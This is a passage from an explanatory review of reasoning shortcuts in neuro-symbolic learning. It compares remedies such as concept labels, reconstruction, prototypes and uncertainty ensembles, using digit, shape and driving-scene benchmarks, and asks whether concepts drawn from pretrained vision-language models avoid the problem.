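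They tested three well-known methods. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that fit the label. Semantic Loss penalises a network for concepts and labels that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Trained only on sums, the three methods identified 8%, 8% and 13% of the digits correctly, about what guessing would give. On a task with three shapes and three colours, concept accuracy was 35–39%, again close to guessing. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* notes that systems trained on labels alone can reach near-perfect label accuracy through shortcuts, so low concept accuracy may not show in the labels.

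Many of the errors came from merging concepts. On the digits, DeepProbLog left about two thirds of the possible concept values unused. But a measure of merging can't detect every shortcut, because a network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still uses both values.

There is less evidence about new tasks. Marconato and colleagues' ambulance example is a thought experiment, without measurements. They also describe work on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In that work, swapped symbols did no harm on a single task but could harm transfer to others.

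### What each remedy rules out

The driving example makes it possible to count what each remedy would achieve if it worked perfectly.

| Remedy | Maps left, including the intended one | Errors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Any confusion among the three "stop" situations |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | 9 | Confusion in the other two "stop" situations |
| Concept labels for all three "stop" situations | 1 | None |
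| Training on the emergency rule too | 4 | Missing or inventing a red light when there is a pedestrian |
| Reconstructing the scene from the concepts | 6 | Exchanging situations without merging them |
| Naming each object separately | 4 | Swapping the two names, or using one for both |
| Reporting uncertainty | 27 | The same as with no remedy, but with a warning |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but in the worst case every combination needs labels, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and fail on the others, much as Yi and colleagues' system did when the colours changed.

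Training on several tasks requires labels for each task, and the tasks have to complement each other. Marconato and colleagues recommend combining addition with multiplication, and say that this leaves only the intended map in their example, which pairs 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. That is wrong, because reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20. The data would also need a pair such as 5 and 5 to rule out this swap.

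Reconstruction adds a decoder that redraws the input from the concepts. If a network labels both 2 and 5 as 4, the decoder can't redraw both correctly because they have the same label. But consistently swapping two labels loses no information, so reconstruction can't rule it out. Redrawing a street is also much harder than redrawing a digit, and may require outlines of the objects.

Processing objects separately prevents a network from mixing up the concepts of different objects, but it can still give the objects the wrong names. Even if slots divided the street scene perfectly, the network could call every pedestrian a red light. If the regions to check for pedestrians and for lights were already specified, only the intended mapping from objects to concepts would remain possible, but that requires an object detector that recognises both.

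Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on the digits. The table gives the concept F1 score, which combines the share of reported concepts that are correct with the share of true concepts that the network finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Encouraging varied concepts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
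| Labelling every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| One labelled image per digit, with prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The last row is their own method. A prototype here is the average vector $m_c$ of the labelled examples of concept $c$. The network assigns an image with vector $z$ to concepts according to distance:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\|z-m_c\|^2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\|z-m_{c'}\|^2}}$$

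*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains why a few examples can be enough. A sum of 10 fits nine pairs of digits, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, but only one pair matches the two images.

The labels alone don't explain the gain on digits. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary networks on the same labelled images plus over 150 altered copies, F1 reached only 0.39–0.55. But on the shapes and colours, this pretraining did almost as well as prototypes (0.90–0.91 against 0.90–0.94). Each concept also seems to need a labelled example. With DeepProbLog, F1 on the shapes and colours fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

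Results on real driving scenes were much worse. With 126 images labelled for 21 concepts, prototypes raised F1 from 0.08 to 0.16, and the scores varied by about 0.15 between runs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia call their improvements remarkable, which is fair for the digits and shapes, but a system with an F1 of 0.16 hasn't learned the driving concepts. The method assumes that examples of a concept form a cluster, but scenes that share a reason for stopping may look very different.

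### Knowing which symbols to distrust

If no remedy is practical, a system can at least report which concepts the labels leave open. For a street with only a pedestrian, it should split the probability between "pedestrian only" and "red light only". Many systems can't do this because they predict each concept independently. If each concept gets a probability of 0.5, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, so the system gives stopping a probability of only 0.75. Training on the correct action penalises this and pushes the network towards one reading, whether or not it is right.

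One method, called bears, trains several concept networks, rewards them for solving the task in different ways and averages their concept predictions. The networks agree on concepts that the labels determine and disagree on the rest. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks are enough. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) trains a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence fits its accuracy at least as well as that of bears, and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar data is at least as high. Both methods need extra computation and neither removes a shortcut, but people can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first.

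### Do symbols from a pretrained model avoid the problem?

A pretrained VLM has learned what "pedestrian" means from many captions before the driving rule is applied. If nobody trains it further on the task, the rule can't distort that meaning. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act partly like concept labels and partly like training on several tasks, but they urge caution.

Stein and colleagues examined questions that Scallop, a system trained on final answers, got right and a prompted Gemini model got wrong. Scallop's symbols were correct in only 14% of these cases for CLEVR, 16% for leaves and none for family relationships, so its lead there came mostly from wrong symbols. In a human evaluation of the leaf descriptions, most participants disagreed with Scallop about the edge in 58.8% of cases and the shape in 60.0%. All these figures come from cases where the two systems disagreed,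 so they don't show how often Scallop's symbols are wrong overall, or how often Gemini's are right. Some of the programs were also so flawed that only wrong symbols could lead to the right answer.

By contrast, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared concept labels from VLMs with those from experts. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are correct, and recall is the share of true concepts that the model reports.

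| Dataset | Best model | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | Grounding DINO | Both above 90% |
| CelebA (faces) | LLaVA | Both just above 67% |
| Shapes3d (simple 3D shapes) | CLIP | Both barely above 30% |

The models did worst on simple shapes, perhaps because such pictures are unlike their training data. Larger models might do better, but researchers rarely use them for this because of the cost. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) also warns that concept bottleneck models with VLM labels can learn substantially worse concepts than ordinary ones do. Even in Sinha and colleagues' system, drawing the symbols from images reduced hallucinated symbols in the rules by at most 50%.

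Unlike reasoning shortcuts, these errors aren't learned to fit the answers, because the VLM is frozen. Under fixed rules, many of them will therefore produce wrong answers that people can notice. People can still miss mistakes that don't change the rule's action, such as calling a pedestrian a red light.

This advantage disappears if the system learns its rules too, because the rules can then adapt to faulty concepts, as the learned classifier did in Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiment. Marconato and colleagues use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for cases where a system gives right answers even though its concepts, its rules or both are wrong. These can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts, and even accurate concept labels don't guarantee that the system learns the right rules.

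A small number of human labels may therefore still be worth collecting, even with a pretrained model. *Concepts Worth Having* proposes using them to refine a VLM's concepts. In a medical case study, *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that an object-based model with labels for 1% of the data did significantly better than DINOv2 when the kind of data changed. However, DINOv2 learned without captions, so this result doesn't show that the object-based model would also beat a VLM.
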